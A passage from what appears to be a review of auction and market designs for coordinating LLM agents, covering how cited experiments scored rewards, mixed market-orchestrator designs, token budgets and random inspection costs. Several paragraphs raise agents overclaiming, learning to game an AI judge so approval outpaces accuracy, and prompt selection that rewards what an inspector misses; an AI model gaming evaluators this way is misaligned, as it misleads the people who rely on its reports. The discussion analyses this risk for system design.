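With the last checker, the owner is better off accepting the first report. Retrying helped on a probability problem with one right answer, but it could lose money on a research report.

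### What decided the reward

Almost all of these tests used tasks whose results somebody could score reliably.

| Test | What decided the reward |
|---|---|
| News Market, HotpotQA and Omni-MATH | Known answers |
| Economy of Minds | Marked answers, measured chip efficiency and data-transfer cost |
| Xu and colleagues | Success in the game or on the route, and reference answers |
| Fradkin and Krishnan's live trial | Software tests |
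| Krishnan's 15 tasks | Scores out of 10, with an exact answer for at least one task |
| Diagon | The buyer's opinion, between agents |

Payment along a chain is more likely to work when the final score is reliable. The tests show that agents can learn from such a score, but they reveal little about what would happen if the principal also accepted reports that were wrong but convincing. *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, by Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, extends the approach to theorem proving, another field where an answer is either valid or not. Its results are preliminary.

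Orchestrators would also be worse off without reliable scores. A router trained on known answers would have to learn from a judge's opinions instead, and a controller would have to assess its workers' output itself. So the results don't imply that orchestrators would outperform markets under those conditions.

Diagon comes closest to comparing a market with an orchestrator when no reliable quality score exists. Liu and colleagues let the buyer decide how much of the price to pay, and pay barely followed quality for middling work (see the section on judging). But they compared the market with agents that did all their own tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether an orchestrator would have judged that work any better.

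News Market could supply the missing comparison. A model without access to the answers could judge the reports, and both the auction and a trained orchestrator would learn from its verdicts. The researchers would use the known answers only afterwards, to measure how often each system was right. If the market's agents learned to game the judge, their approval rate would rise faster than their accuracy, and the experiment would show whether the same happened with the orchestrator.

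### Mixed designs

Many of the systems described here combine the two approaches. Gemp and colleagues use a central assessor and let agents set the monetary value of its ratings. According to Gemp and colleagues, *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) uses auctions to assign tasks to contractors, who may subcontract parts of them. Each agent estimates only its own costs, and one central model estimates the value of the work.

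This gives the job of judging quality to a model that doesn't profit from overclaiming. Agents still have to estimate their own costs, which the models in MarketBench did badly, but an owner with logs of past jobs could correct those estimates.

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) also combines a market with central control. Model providers submit bids, a central buyer assigns the query, and payment follows an evaluation of the result. The design models a provider's chance of success by how well its ability matches the task's difficulty. The design still depends on the evaluation, because the buyer gets the task's value only if the answer meets the buyer's needs.

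An auction can ration messages between agents as well as work. In *Cost-Effective Communication*, by Fan, Zhang and colleagues, agents bid for the right to speak to one another. A trained network estimates how much each message would help the team per token. A central auctioneer then chooses the set of messages with the highest total bids that fits within a token budget. Depending on the network's estimate, an agent sends a full message, a summary, a few keywords or nothing. The system used 6.25 million tokens on a set of school mathematics problems, and Fan and colleagues say that some earlier methods used tens of millions. In the report example, such a rule might stop the retriever from sending the analyst 40 pages when two would do. The trials used an old GPT-4 model and tasks with fixed answers, so they don't show whether the network could accurately estimate the value of a caveat in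 a research report.

A market that uses few tokens can also be the first stage of a process that uses more. In Fradkin and Krishnan's trial, the market left 21 of 50 tasks unsolved in its first run. The setup that used the most comparable figure here needed 321 million tokens for all 50 tasks. If the owner had sent it only those 21, and they had needed its average number of tokens per task, the two stages together would have used about 141 million. As with any retry, this works only if the owner can tell which tasks the market failed.

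The owner can keep the steps that are hardest to verify out of the market. For example, it might let agents bid to extract figures from tables, because a program can check the results, but assign the analysis to a careful analyst and inspect that work directly. If a thorough inspection costs $0.20 and the owner inspects one report in five at random, inspection costs an average of $0.04 per report and leaves a surplus of $0.46, before the cost of assigning the work. Ten inspections should turn up about one wrong report if the analyst is careful and five if it is careless, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. The owner can then rewrite a careless analyst's prompt or use another model, without fining anyone. But if it keeps the prompts that pass inspection most often, it is again selecting for whatever the inspector fails to notice.
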